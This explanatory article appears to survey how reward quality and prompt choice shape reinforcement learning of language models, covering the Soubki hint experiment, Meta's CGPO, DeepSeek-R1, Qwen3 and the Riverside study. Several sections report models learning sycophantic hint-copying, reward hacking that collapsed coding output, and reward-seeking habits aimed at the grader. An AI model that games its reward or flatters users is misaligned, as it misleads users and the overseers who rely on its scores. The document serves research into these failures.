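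Unequal starting ability also produces unequal gains, even with perfect rewards. If a policy has a 50 percent chance of answering each question on a topic correctly, the quality spread is 0.5. At 2 percent, the spread is 0.14. The spread is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails, and then reweighting its existing responses cannot change its accuracy, whatever the reward.

### Hints that were right too often

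Soubki and colleagues call a property a *hitchhiker* if training changes how common it is even though the reward does not target it. They compare hitchhikers to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared within a few generations in a Soviet experiment that bred foxes only for tameness.

They first trained a simulated policy that chose among 16 actions on each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. Actions also had a second property, which was more common among good actions in some versions of the simulation and among bad ones in others. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the policy chose actions with this property more often when it was more common among good actions, and less often when it was more common among bad ones.

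The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and arithmetic questions with four options. In a typical prompt, the model had to calculate (36 + 22) × 6 and was given a hint that another person had suggested option D. The reward was 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the version of the training data, and a control version had no hints. Each version had three training runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

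Soubki and colleagues measured *sycophancy*, here meaning that the model gives an answer because the user suggested it. They asked each of 512 new questions with two different wrong hints, one at a time, and measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. Comparing two wrong hints prevents a model from appearing sycophantic just because it is bad at arithmetic or tends to choose option B.

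Sycophancy ended near zero in the control runs and in those where hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs with 50 percent hint accuracy, and in two of the three runs each at 75 and 90 percent. The control models answered 99 percent of the questions correctly when shown them without hints, so the task was not too hard for the model.

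The dividing line is about where one would expect, because random guessing among four options succeeds 25 percent of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time is an improvement for a model that can't yet do the sums. Once the model copies on nearly every question, it probably has trouble stopping. It learns nothing from a question when all eight responses follow the hint, so it can learn only from the rare question where one response works out the sum. The runs with identical settings that ended differently suggest that chance decided early on whether the model learned to do arithmetic or to copy. Three runs per version are too few to show how often each would happen.

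The reward in this experiment was error-free, giving 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. The model still learned the bad habit of copying hints, because doing so earned reward on the training questions. Less reliable hints would have helped, but better grading of correctness would not have. Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking because the reward need not explicitly target the traits that develop. The two are hard to separate here, since a model that copies hints earns reward meant for arithmetic. But the distinction matters to a developer looking for the fault, who would find nothing wrong with the grader.

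They also compared the measured change in sycophancy with the sum of the covariances over all 100 updates. The two differed by less than 0.016 at the end, averaged over the runs in each version. Because the equation is true by definition for a fixed property, a mismatch could come only from sampling error or a calculation mistake. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that a few responses per question are enough to estimate the covariances in a real model.

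In a further experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate components. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that a given text always produced the same feature values. Before training, five features correlated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. The features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active, but these changes levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. The initial correlation therefore indicated the direction of the change but not its size or duration.

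### Habits that pay in many domains

The hint experiment uses one kind of task, but developers train models on many at once. Training in every domain reinforces a habit that helps on all of them, while a skill specific to one domain is reinforced only there. The habit that most worries safety researchers is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that rather than simply doing the task.

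*Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores this with a simple mathematical model that divides responses by whether they involve reward-seeking. Each type has its own success rate, which improves with practice. In one case, reward-seeking succeeds more often at the start and carries over from one training environment to another, while ordinary skills hardly do. Reward-seeking can then become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If skills such as careful checking carry over just as well, variety helps them too.

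*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, extends this line of work with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines. Such measurements would let researchers test the arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative. The covariance equation gives the total change in a trait, while Apollo Research wants to identify which pressure caused the change so that a developer can remove that pressure.

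When reward quality is uneven, a bad habit learned where the grader is weak may spread to other domains. If flattery earns reward on advice, and agreeing with the user also happens to earn reward on some code tasks, both domains push the policy the same way. Good habits can spread too. For example, a verifier that penalizes confident errors in mathematics may encourage caution that carries over to medical questions.

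### Why the formula does not predict transfer

The exact equation applies in any domain, including one the model wasn't trained on. For example, to measure how training on code changed the quality of advice, a developer can take advice responses from the old policy, compute their weights under the new one, and calculate the covariance between weight and quality. The weights come from comparing the two policies, so this works only after the update, which is why Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting tool rather than a forecast.

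The small-update formula makes forecasts, but only by assuming that the change in each response's probability depends on its own reward. Advice responses get no reward when the policy trains on code. Their probabilities still change because the same network weights produce both kinds of text, and the formula doesn't describe that connection.

The hint experiment shows that the shortcut can fail. Every hint in the evaluation questions was wrong, so copying one could never have earned a reward there. The small-update formula, applied to those questions alone, predicts that copying will decline. In several runs, copying rose to almost 100 percent because the model had learned it on questions where hints were often right. Researchers therefore have to measure how far skills and habits carry over between domains. The worked example also gave code and advice the same step size, but step sizes may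 differ in practice because some domains produce larger gradients than others.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Correlation is one of four factors in the small-update formula, so a reward model that ranks responses less accurately can still raise quality faster. In the worked example, a reward model with a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 1 would raise quality by 0.025 per update, more than five times the 0.0045 from one with a correlation of 0.9 and a spread of 0.1. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* uses this effect to prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

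If the spread of reward scores is small in every domain, a larger step size can compensate. But training usually uses one step size for all domains, so a reward model that spreads its scores more widely for code answers than for advice answers will tilt training towards code, even if it ranks both equally well. GRPO removes this imbalance by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this also magnifies noise.

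Errors can also differ in how much damage they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them into harmful, benign and beneficial by their effect on how fast true reward rises. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, the score that sets a response's probability (its logit) grows at the rate

probability of the response × its advantage

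The formula behind the worked example leaves out the first factor and lets rare responses grow in probability as readily as common ones. Ordinary policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, have a much weaker effect on rare responses.

This makes some errors nearly harmless. If the reward model scores a bad response wrongly but still below the policy's average reward, that response generally won't gain probability. A wrong score for a very improbable response also has little effect, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues' proof requires the response to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so an error that is harmless in a short run may not be harmless in a long one.

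The same factor can stall the policy on partly correct answers. Suppose that, on a hard programming task, 79 percent of its attempts fail every test, 20 percent pass half of them, and 1 percent pass them all. The true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average is 0.11. The half-right programs get a push of 0.20 × 0.39 = 0.078, and the fully right ones get 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.009. The policy therefore moves mostly towards half-right programs. Once these dominate, the average reward is near 0.5 and fully right programs are still rare, so progress becomes very slow. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long.

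Now suppose the grader wrongly gives half-right programs a reward of 0. The average reward falls to 0.01, and only fully right programs have a positive advantage, so the error removes the trap. A benchmark would still penalize the reward model for this error, because half-right programs are better than useless ones.

Partial credit has the same problem when a verifier supplies the reward. Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning if the starting policy is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. However, they use exact gradients, while real training samples a limited number of attempts per task. A policy that succeeds 1 percent of the time and makes eight attempts per task will produce at least one success on only about 8 percent of tasks. Without partial credit, it learns nothing from the other 92 percent. With 64 attempts, it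 succeeds at least once on nearly half of the tasks. Whether partial credit helps depends on the number of attempts as well as on the starting policy.

The trap also resembles the hint experiment. A weak model can easily find the mediocre strategy of copying a hint that is right half the time, but at first it seldom manages the better strategy of working out the sum.

Shang and colleagues used their categories to design new accuracy measures that give more weight to errors likely to do harm. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted a policy's performance after RLHF better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Their central point is that a reward's usefulness depends on the policy it trains. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that the reward models built on Llama Instruct scored highest on the benchmark but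 barely improved a Tulu policy. The cause of that result has not been established, since nobody has sorted those reward models' errors by the harm they did to that policy.

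## Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen: why code and maths moved from reward models to verifiers

In 2024, developers who wanted one model to be good at several kinds of task usually trained it on a weighted sum of learned reward models. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Meta trained a model on chat, mathematics and code with learned rewards, it improved at chat but almost stopped producing code that passed tests. Four months after the paper appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe that used no reward model for mathematics or code, and Alibaba's Qwen team soon published a similar one.

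### Meta's coding collapse

Meta fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, mostly on open data, for five tasks: general chat, following precise instructions, mathematics and code, engagement (writing replies that users would "like"), and handling requests with harmful intent. It also trained three reward models on preference pairs. One of them, for helpfulness, covered chat, instructions, mathematics and code. After a short warm-up with DPO, Meta trained one copy of the policy with PPO and others with a new method that adds judges.

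The table gives scores in percent. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a strong language model to compare a policy's replies with those of a reference model. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems with unit tests. "Four examples" means the prompt shows four solved problems before the new one.

| Test | After warm-up | After PPO | With judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |
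| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 88 | 91 | 93 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 |
| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 |

PPO nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score but cut the HumanEval score (with no examples in the prompt) to 0.6 percent, or one problem solved out of 164. The drop came only after some training, and in a closely related run it began after about 180 of 600 steps.

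The same policy could still program, since it solved 66 percent of HumanEval and 62 percent of MBPP when the prompt contained four examples. Because of PPO, it probably no longer put its answers in a form the test program could run unless the prompt included examples. The scores before PPO support this reading, because the model already solved only 15 percent of HumanEval without examples and 70 percent with them. The damage was still serious for users, who rarely supply four solved examples when they ask for a function.

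Both maths scores rose slightly under PPO, so a learned reward does not ruin performance in every domain that has right and wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues call the coding collapse severe reward hacking and blame the reward model. They argue that training on preferences does not prepare a reward model to make fine distinctions, such as whether an answer is correct. In one of their examples, the problem is to calculate 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36). The reward model gave 4.75 to a response that lost the minus sign and answered 15, but 4.59 to a response with the correct answer, −15. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the wrong answer a 54 percent chance of being preferred.

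In another example, the policy has to write a function that recognises perfect cubes. One response, which checks the number against a long typed list of cubes, several of them wrong, scored 1.8. The other, which computes a root, scored only 0.96, though Xu and colleagues label it as high quality. The second program is also wrong, because it uses Python's integer square root instead of a cube root and so returns "false" for 27. Unit tests would have rejected both programs, and the mislabelled example shows how easily people miss errors when they grade code by reading it.

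### A veto for wrong answers

Meta's remedy, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), keeps the reward models and adds judges that can veto a response. Each update has six steps:

1. Meta sorts the prompts by task. Each task has its own choice of reward model, judges and training settings.
2. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
3. The judges check every response. For mathematics, a script takes the answer from the last sentence and compares it with the key. For code, it runs unit tests, and for precise instructions it matches strings. Language models check for needless refusals, unsafe content and factual errors, the last with a reference answer.
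4. A response that fails any check gets a reward of zero. One that passes them all gets a number between 0 and 1, which is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats a baseline response to the same prompt.
5. The reward shrinks as the response becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, and reaches zero at a limit that differs by task.
6. The optimiser subtracts the average reward, computes an update for each task, and adds the updates together with fixed weights.

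Suppose the baseline response to the fraction problem has a raw score of 4.0. The reward model then gives the wrong response a 0.68 chance of beating the baseline and the right one a 0.64 chance. Training on these two numbers alone would move the policy slightly towards dropping the minus sign. With the maths judge, the wrong response gets 0 instead of 0.68. Subtracting the average, and leaving out step 5, gives the right response an advantage of +0.32 and the wrong one −0.32.

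The reward model still ranks the responses that pass, so it can favour the more readable of two working programs.

These steps describe CRPG, the version in the table. A second version, CRRAFT, trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring response that passed the checks. A third builds on DPO and did worse on most tests.

Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that CGPO beat PPO by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5 on Arena-Hard and 5 on HumanEval, but no single version of CGPO achieved all three gains. The Arena-Hard gain came from CRRAFT, which scored 36.8, and the HumanEval gain came from CRPG with four examples in the prompt. The AlpacaEval figure does not match the results table, where CRPG leads PPO by 1.1 points and CRRAFT, at 43.2, leads by 18.4. A CRRAFT score of 32.2 would give the 7.4-point gain, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. On HumanEval without examples, the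 difference is much larger, at about 75 points.

Meta then repeated the CRPG run without the judges and changed nothing else. Coding scores without examples fell after 180 steps, much as they had under PPO. Scores on mathematics, and on coding with examples, still rose, but by less than with the judges. This run still treated each task separately, so separate treatment was not enough to prevent the coding decline without the judges.

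It is less clear how much programming skill the judges added. The coding judge fails a correct program if it cannot find the code in the response, and Xu and colleagues expect this strictness to teach the policy to follow formatting instructions. From warm-up to the end of the CRPG run, HumanEval scores rose by 61 points without examples in the prompt, but by only one point with them. This suggests that the model mostly learned to present code so that a program could extract and run it, though it probably gained some programming skill too.

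The judges were less successful on safety. The CRPG policy broke the safety rules in 5 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent after PPO, though it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (4 percent, compared with 12 percent).

Meta also trained harder on some tasks than on others. For mathematics, code and precise instructions, where the checks are exact, it let the policy move further from the starting model and sampled more responses per prompt. For chat, it set a stricter limit and sampled fewer. The covariance formula in the previous section gives the gain from one update, but the total gain also depends on how much training a developer risks in that domain. A reliable reward therefore improves each update and lets the developer risk more of them.

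### DeepSeek-R1 and the last 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) takes this difference in training much further. DeepSeek trained the first of the paper's two models, R1-Zero, from its base model, V3-Base, using GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. A script compared final maths answers with a key, and a compiler ran competition programs against test cases. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

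DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for code and maths because it had observed that policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model to keep up would also take a lot of computation and complicate training.

Building a good verifier also took work. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming competition sites that do not publish their test cases. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek discarded any test that a correct human submission failed, then selected from the remainder tests that exposed incorrect submissions. The method needs a large stock of solutions already known to be right or wrong, which most fields outside competitive programming lack.

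R1-Zero's skills were lopsided. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, it followed every instruction in only 46.6 percent of the prompts. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and used four stages:

1. Supervised training on a few thousand readable, conversational examples of reasoning (the "cold start").
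2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Supervised training on about 800,000 examples.
4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts together.

The language reward was the share of words in the intended language. It slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read.

For general prompts in the last stage, DeepSeek used two learned reward models. To train the helpfulness model, it had its V3 model judge pairs of responses four times each, shuffling the order to counter position bias, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. To counter length bias, it also ensured that preferred and rejected responses were similar in length overall. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored the whole response, including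 the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final summary.

Despite these precautions, DeepSeek limited how long the policy trained with the reward models, but set no such limit on the rule-based rewards for reasoning. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts with preference rewards only in the final 400. It found that more steps with preference rewards may lead to reward hacking.

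R1's scores changed as follows. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, and the other scores are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | Reasoning RL | Supervised data | Mixed RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
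| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Each reinforcement learning stage mostly improved the abilities its rewards measured. The reasoning stage added 15 points on AIME and almost nothing on IFEval, while the Arena-Hard score fell by nearly 4 points. The mixed stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, but only 1.7 on AIME.

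However, the pattern is weaker than it looks from these figures. Most of the AIME gain in the reasoning stage made up for a drop during the cold start. SimpleQA scores also recovered in that stage, although the benchmark tests recall of facts rather than reasoning. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the mixed stage, more than in either of the two stages before it.

The jump on Arena-Hard may also overstate the improvement users would notice. DeepSeek had V3 judge the training pairs for the helpfulness reward model using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The policy therefore trained on a reward that resembled the test, although GPT-4 judged the test itself.

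Verifiers also influenced the supervised data. For most of the 800,000 examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses from the model after the reasoning stage and kept only the correct ones. For some tasks that no simple rule could check, V3 compared the response with a reference answer. Mathematics and code made up 75 percent of the final set. For writing, translation and other general tasks, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's older training data. DeepSeek could therefore generate many new examples in domains with a good verifier.

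A verifier also has to be fast. Software engineering tasks have tests, but the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on these tasks, and R1 was not much better than V3 at them. R1's uneven ability within programming is therefore due at least partly to slow tests rather than inaccurate rewards.

DeepSeek says that a dependable reward is hard to build for writing and similar tasks. For these tasks it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and it describes larger-scale training on them as an open challenge.

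### Qwen3: gains in instructions and tools, small losses in maths and code

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the two largest Qwen3 models in a similar order. The first stage was supervised training on worked solutions. The Qwen team removed questions that were hard to verify, including requests for general text. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 questions with verifiers, which raised the largest model's AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. The third stage used supervised training to teach the model to answer either with long reasoning ("thinking mode") or without it. The fourth was reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks.

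The fourth stage used three reward sources. Rules checked things like format and whether the response followed precise instructions. Where a rule might reject a correct answer because of its wording, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the response with a reference answer. For queries without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses, to make them more helpful and engaging.

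The Qwen team published a capability profile of the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode:

| Test | Reasoning RL | Mode training (supervised) | General RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| BFCL v3 (public test of tool use) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| CounterFactQA (in-house, false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
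| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

Over the last two stages, scores rose by 12 points on IFEval and 22 on ToolUse, but fell by 2.4 on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems. The team accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

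General reinforcement learning can account for only part of that loss. The AIME score fell by 2.4 points, 1.9 of them during the supervised stage, when the model received no rewards. The later half-point drop could be due to chance, which can move the score by about a point with 30 questions and 64 attempts at each. More than half of the 2.7-point drop on LiveCodeBench did occur in the general stage. But without long reasoning, the same model's AIME score rose from 28.5 to 31.0 in that stage, and its LiveCodeBench score barely changed.

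The gain in tool use is also uncertain. ToolUse is the team's own test, and it scores details such as whether the model's calls have the right format and parameters. On the public test, the model improved by only 1.3 points over the two stages.

Poor rewards probably don't explain the changes in this table. Scores in mathematics and code fell slightly, even though both have good verifiers. Scores in instruction following and tool use rose, and their rewards don't depend on taste either, because rules check the instructions and tools return real results during training. The choice of tasks seems to have influenced these gains and losses more than the accuracy of the rewards did.

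The leading reward models on RewardBench 2 scored lowest on precise instructions. Because the Qwen team could use rules instead of a reward model, instruction following became one of the domains where the policy improved most.

Six of the eight Qwen3 models skipped these stages. The Qwen team trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's token probabilities. The team compared distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. A small model can therefore acquire much of its teacher's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, including any effects of the teacher's rewards, without training on a reward itself.

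The same comparison shows a limit of verifiers. Before reinforcement learning, the small model solved 90 percent of the AIME questions at least once in 64 attempts. Afterwards, more of its attempts were correct, but the share of questions it solved at least once was still 90 percent. One would expect this if the reward mainly raised the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce. Distillation raised the share to 93.3 percent, a difference of one question.

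### Reward sources in 2026

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. A program that checks answers scores consistently, uses almost no compute, is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and lets the developer see exactly what training encourages. The book reserves learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness. It also acknowledges that it chose most of its example tasks partly because they were verifiable. The Qwen team similarly removed questions that were hard to verify. Such choices can make a model's abilities uneven even when the rewards are accurate, because they leave some skills out of that part of training.

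*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on fully and partly verifiable tasks in a single GRPO run, rather than in separate verifier and general stages. Each prompt has a rubric, and each criterion is scored in a way that suits it. For a mathematics question, the rubric may contain a single criterion that a program checks, in which case the method is identical to RLVR. For other tasks, the reward combines exact checks with softer judgements.

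This removes the need to choose one reward source for a whole domain. A program could check a report's word count and figures, and a judge could assess its clarity. But this approach also loses DeepSeek's simple protection of adding the weaker reward only near the end of training. If the softer criteria apply throughout, the policy has longer to exploit them, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts.

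DeepSeek's newer models do well on some of the writing tasks that its 2025 paper considered hard to reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical writing in Chinese. V4-Pro won 350 of 527 comparisons on reports and lost 162. The two were closer on news articles, where V4-Pro won 27 and lost 22. Better rewards could explain these results, but so could a stronger base model or better writing examples.

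### Why stage-by-stage results cannot isolate the reward

The stage tables for R1 and Qwen3 have the same problem. When DeepSeek moved from supervised data to mixed reinforcement learning, it changed the training method, the prompts and the source of the reward at once. R1's 25-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 could have come from the reward models, from practice on general prompts, or from the 1,300 steps of reasoning training that came first. In its main results, DeepSeek did not report a score for the model just before it added the preference rewards.

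Training length is a particular problem because developers choose it partly according to reward quality. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, while R1 trained on preference rewards for 400. If a model ends up better at mathematics than at advice, it may have learned more per step from the verifier, or it may have trained for many more steps. Both count towards the total effect of having a verifier, but a developer has to separate them to know whether a more accurate reward would improve advice at the same training length.

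Meta's run without judges comes closest to a controlled test, since it kept the prompts, the reward models and the optimiser the same. It shows that adding a verifier to a learned reward prevented the coding collapse, but not how a verifier alone would compare with a reward model alone, or whether training on verifiable prompts would have helped with either. Answering those questions requires an experiment that varies the prompts and the reward independently.

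## The Riverside experiment: separating the prompts from the reward

Yin and colleagues, at the University of California, Riverside, ran an experiment of this kind. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, many times with the same optimiser and the same number of prompts, and changed only where the prompts came from and what scored the answers. Each run used 5,000 prompts, drawn from three pools:

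- Maths: competition problems with reference answers.
- Multi-subject: questions from the web with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering, with some business, economics and history.
- Chat: requests from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, with no reference answers. One asks for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4 percent concern mathematics or statistics.

Either a verifier or a reward model scored the answers. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leaders on RewardBench 2. A verifier can't score the chat prompts, so no run combined the two. Each run lasted 60 rounds of PPO, with 1,024 responses per round, and took about three hours on eight GPUs.

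### Maths and code scores rise under either reward

The table gives final scores in percent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and the AlpacaEval 2 score is a win rate adjusted for answer length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
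| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts improved maths about as much as training on maths prompts did. The two scores, 79.8 and 79.2, differ by three problems out of 500. HumanEval rose by about 24 points even in the runs on maths prompts, which include almost no programming.

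Reinforcement learning seems to matter here, not just exposure to chat. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to imitate 5,000 conversations from another chat dataset, its MATH500 score fell to 46.2.

The researchers also checked whether the maths gains came from better formatting. A second language model sorted the wrong answers into those with faulty reasoning and those with sound reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent of all problems to about 20 percent, so the models did get better at solving them. Format errors were rare even before training, at 1.8 percent.

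There was no such check for code, where other results suggest that format matters a lot. After one pass through the maths prompts with the verifier, the HumanEval score was 7.3 percent, far below that of the untrained model. After five passes it was 81.1 percent. A model is unlikely to forget how to program and relearn it within 20 updates, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learns the response format. The untrained 8-billion-parameter version of the model also scored only 32.9 percent, well below the smaller version. Much of the gain in code therefore probably comes from learning to present programs properly, as it did in Meta's runs.

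The maths gains came quickly. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts and 15 rounds raised MATH500 to 76.4, nearly two-thirds of the full improvement. Training probably brought out ability the base model already had. Results on 90 problems from recent AIME exams fit this explanation. Maths training with the verifier nearly doubled the success rate of a single attempt, from 7.7 to 14.3 percent. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose much less, from 33.3 to 38.9 percent.

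### Conversation depends on the prompts and the reward together

The AlpacaEval 2 scores show how the two factors combine:

| Prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Multi-subject | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat | – | 61.2 |

Replacing the verifier with the reward model adds 4.4 points on maths prompts but 12.7 on multi-subject prompts. The reward model can improve only qualities that vary between responses to the same prompt. Solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are right, while answers to an economics question also differ in how well they explain.

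The maths run with a verifier and the chat run differ by 31.3 points. Changing the reward first accounts for 4.4 of those points, and then changing the prompts accounts for the other 26.9. Nobody can measure the split in the opposite order, because a verifier can't score chat prompts. But a developer who improves the reward while training on the wrong prompts should expect little improvement in conversation.

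More verifiable questions didn't close the gap either. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model of the same size, was trained on 46 times as many multi-subject prompts with the same verifier and scored 30.3. More chat prompts did help, raising the score from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also meant more training updates.

Maths training with a verifier still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9. Most of that gain probably came from the base model learning to answer a question and stop, rather than from maths training transferring to conversation. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the base model's responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3 percent after maths training. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which can already hold a conversation. Maths training with the verifier raised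 its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same asymmetry as the smaller one.

In an independent check at Princeton, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example answers, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward model for chat prompts and a verifier for maths prompts. Scores on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, run from −100 to 100.

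| Prompts | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 13.0 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| Chat | 18.8 | 46.7 | 33.2 |
| Half chat, half maths | 21.4 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| Maths | 21.5 | 25.3 | −7.4 |

Maths training again did almost nothing for conversation, and chat training produced about two-thirds of the maths gain.

However, the transfer to maths nearly disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In that version, the MATH-500 score rose from 18.8 to 19.4 after chat training and to 24.7 after maths training. The Riverside runs did not use long reasoning, so their most surprising result may not hold for the reasoning models that laboratories now train.

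### Combining the two rewards

Laboratories usually want both kinds of skill, so Yin and colleagues also tried three ways of combining the training. The simplest was to mix maths and chat prompts and score everything with the reward model. This kept the maths gains and most of the conversational ones.

The second way used the same mixture but used the verifier to score the maths half. MATH500 rose from 78.6 to 81.0 and AIME from 12.9 to 14.1, while AlpacaEval 2 fell from 54.0 to 46.5. The maths advantage is doubtful because a repeat of the run with only the reward model, using a different random seed, scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than the difference between the two seeds, but Arena-Hard did not change, and the result may depend on how the rewards were scaled. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two rewards closer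 to the same scale. This divisor affects how strongly each half of the data influences the policy, and they report results for no other value.

The third way was to train in two stages. Training on maths with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave the best maths score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2 on MATH500, and scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard. The opposite order scored 80.4 on MATH500 and 80.2 on Arena-Hard, but the maths stage cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. Two stages mean twice as much training, so these scores don't show that a sequence beats a mixture of the same length.

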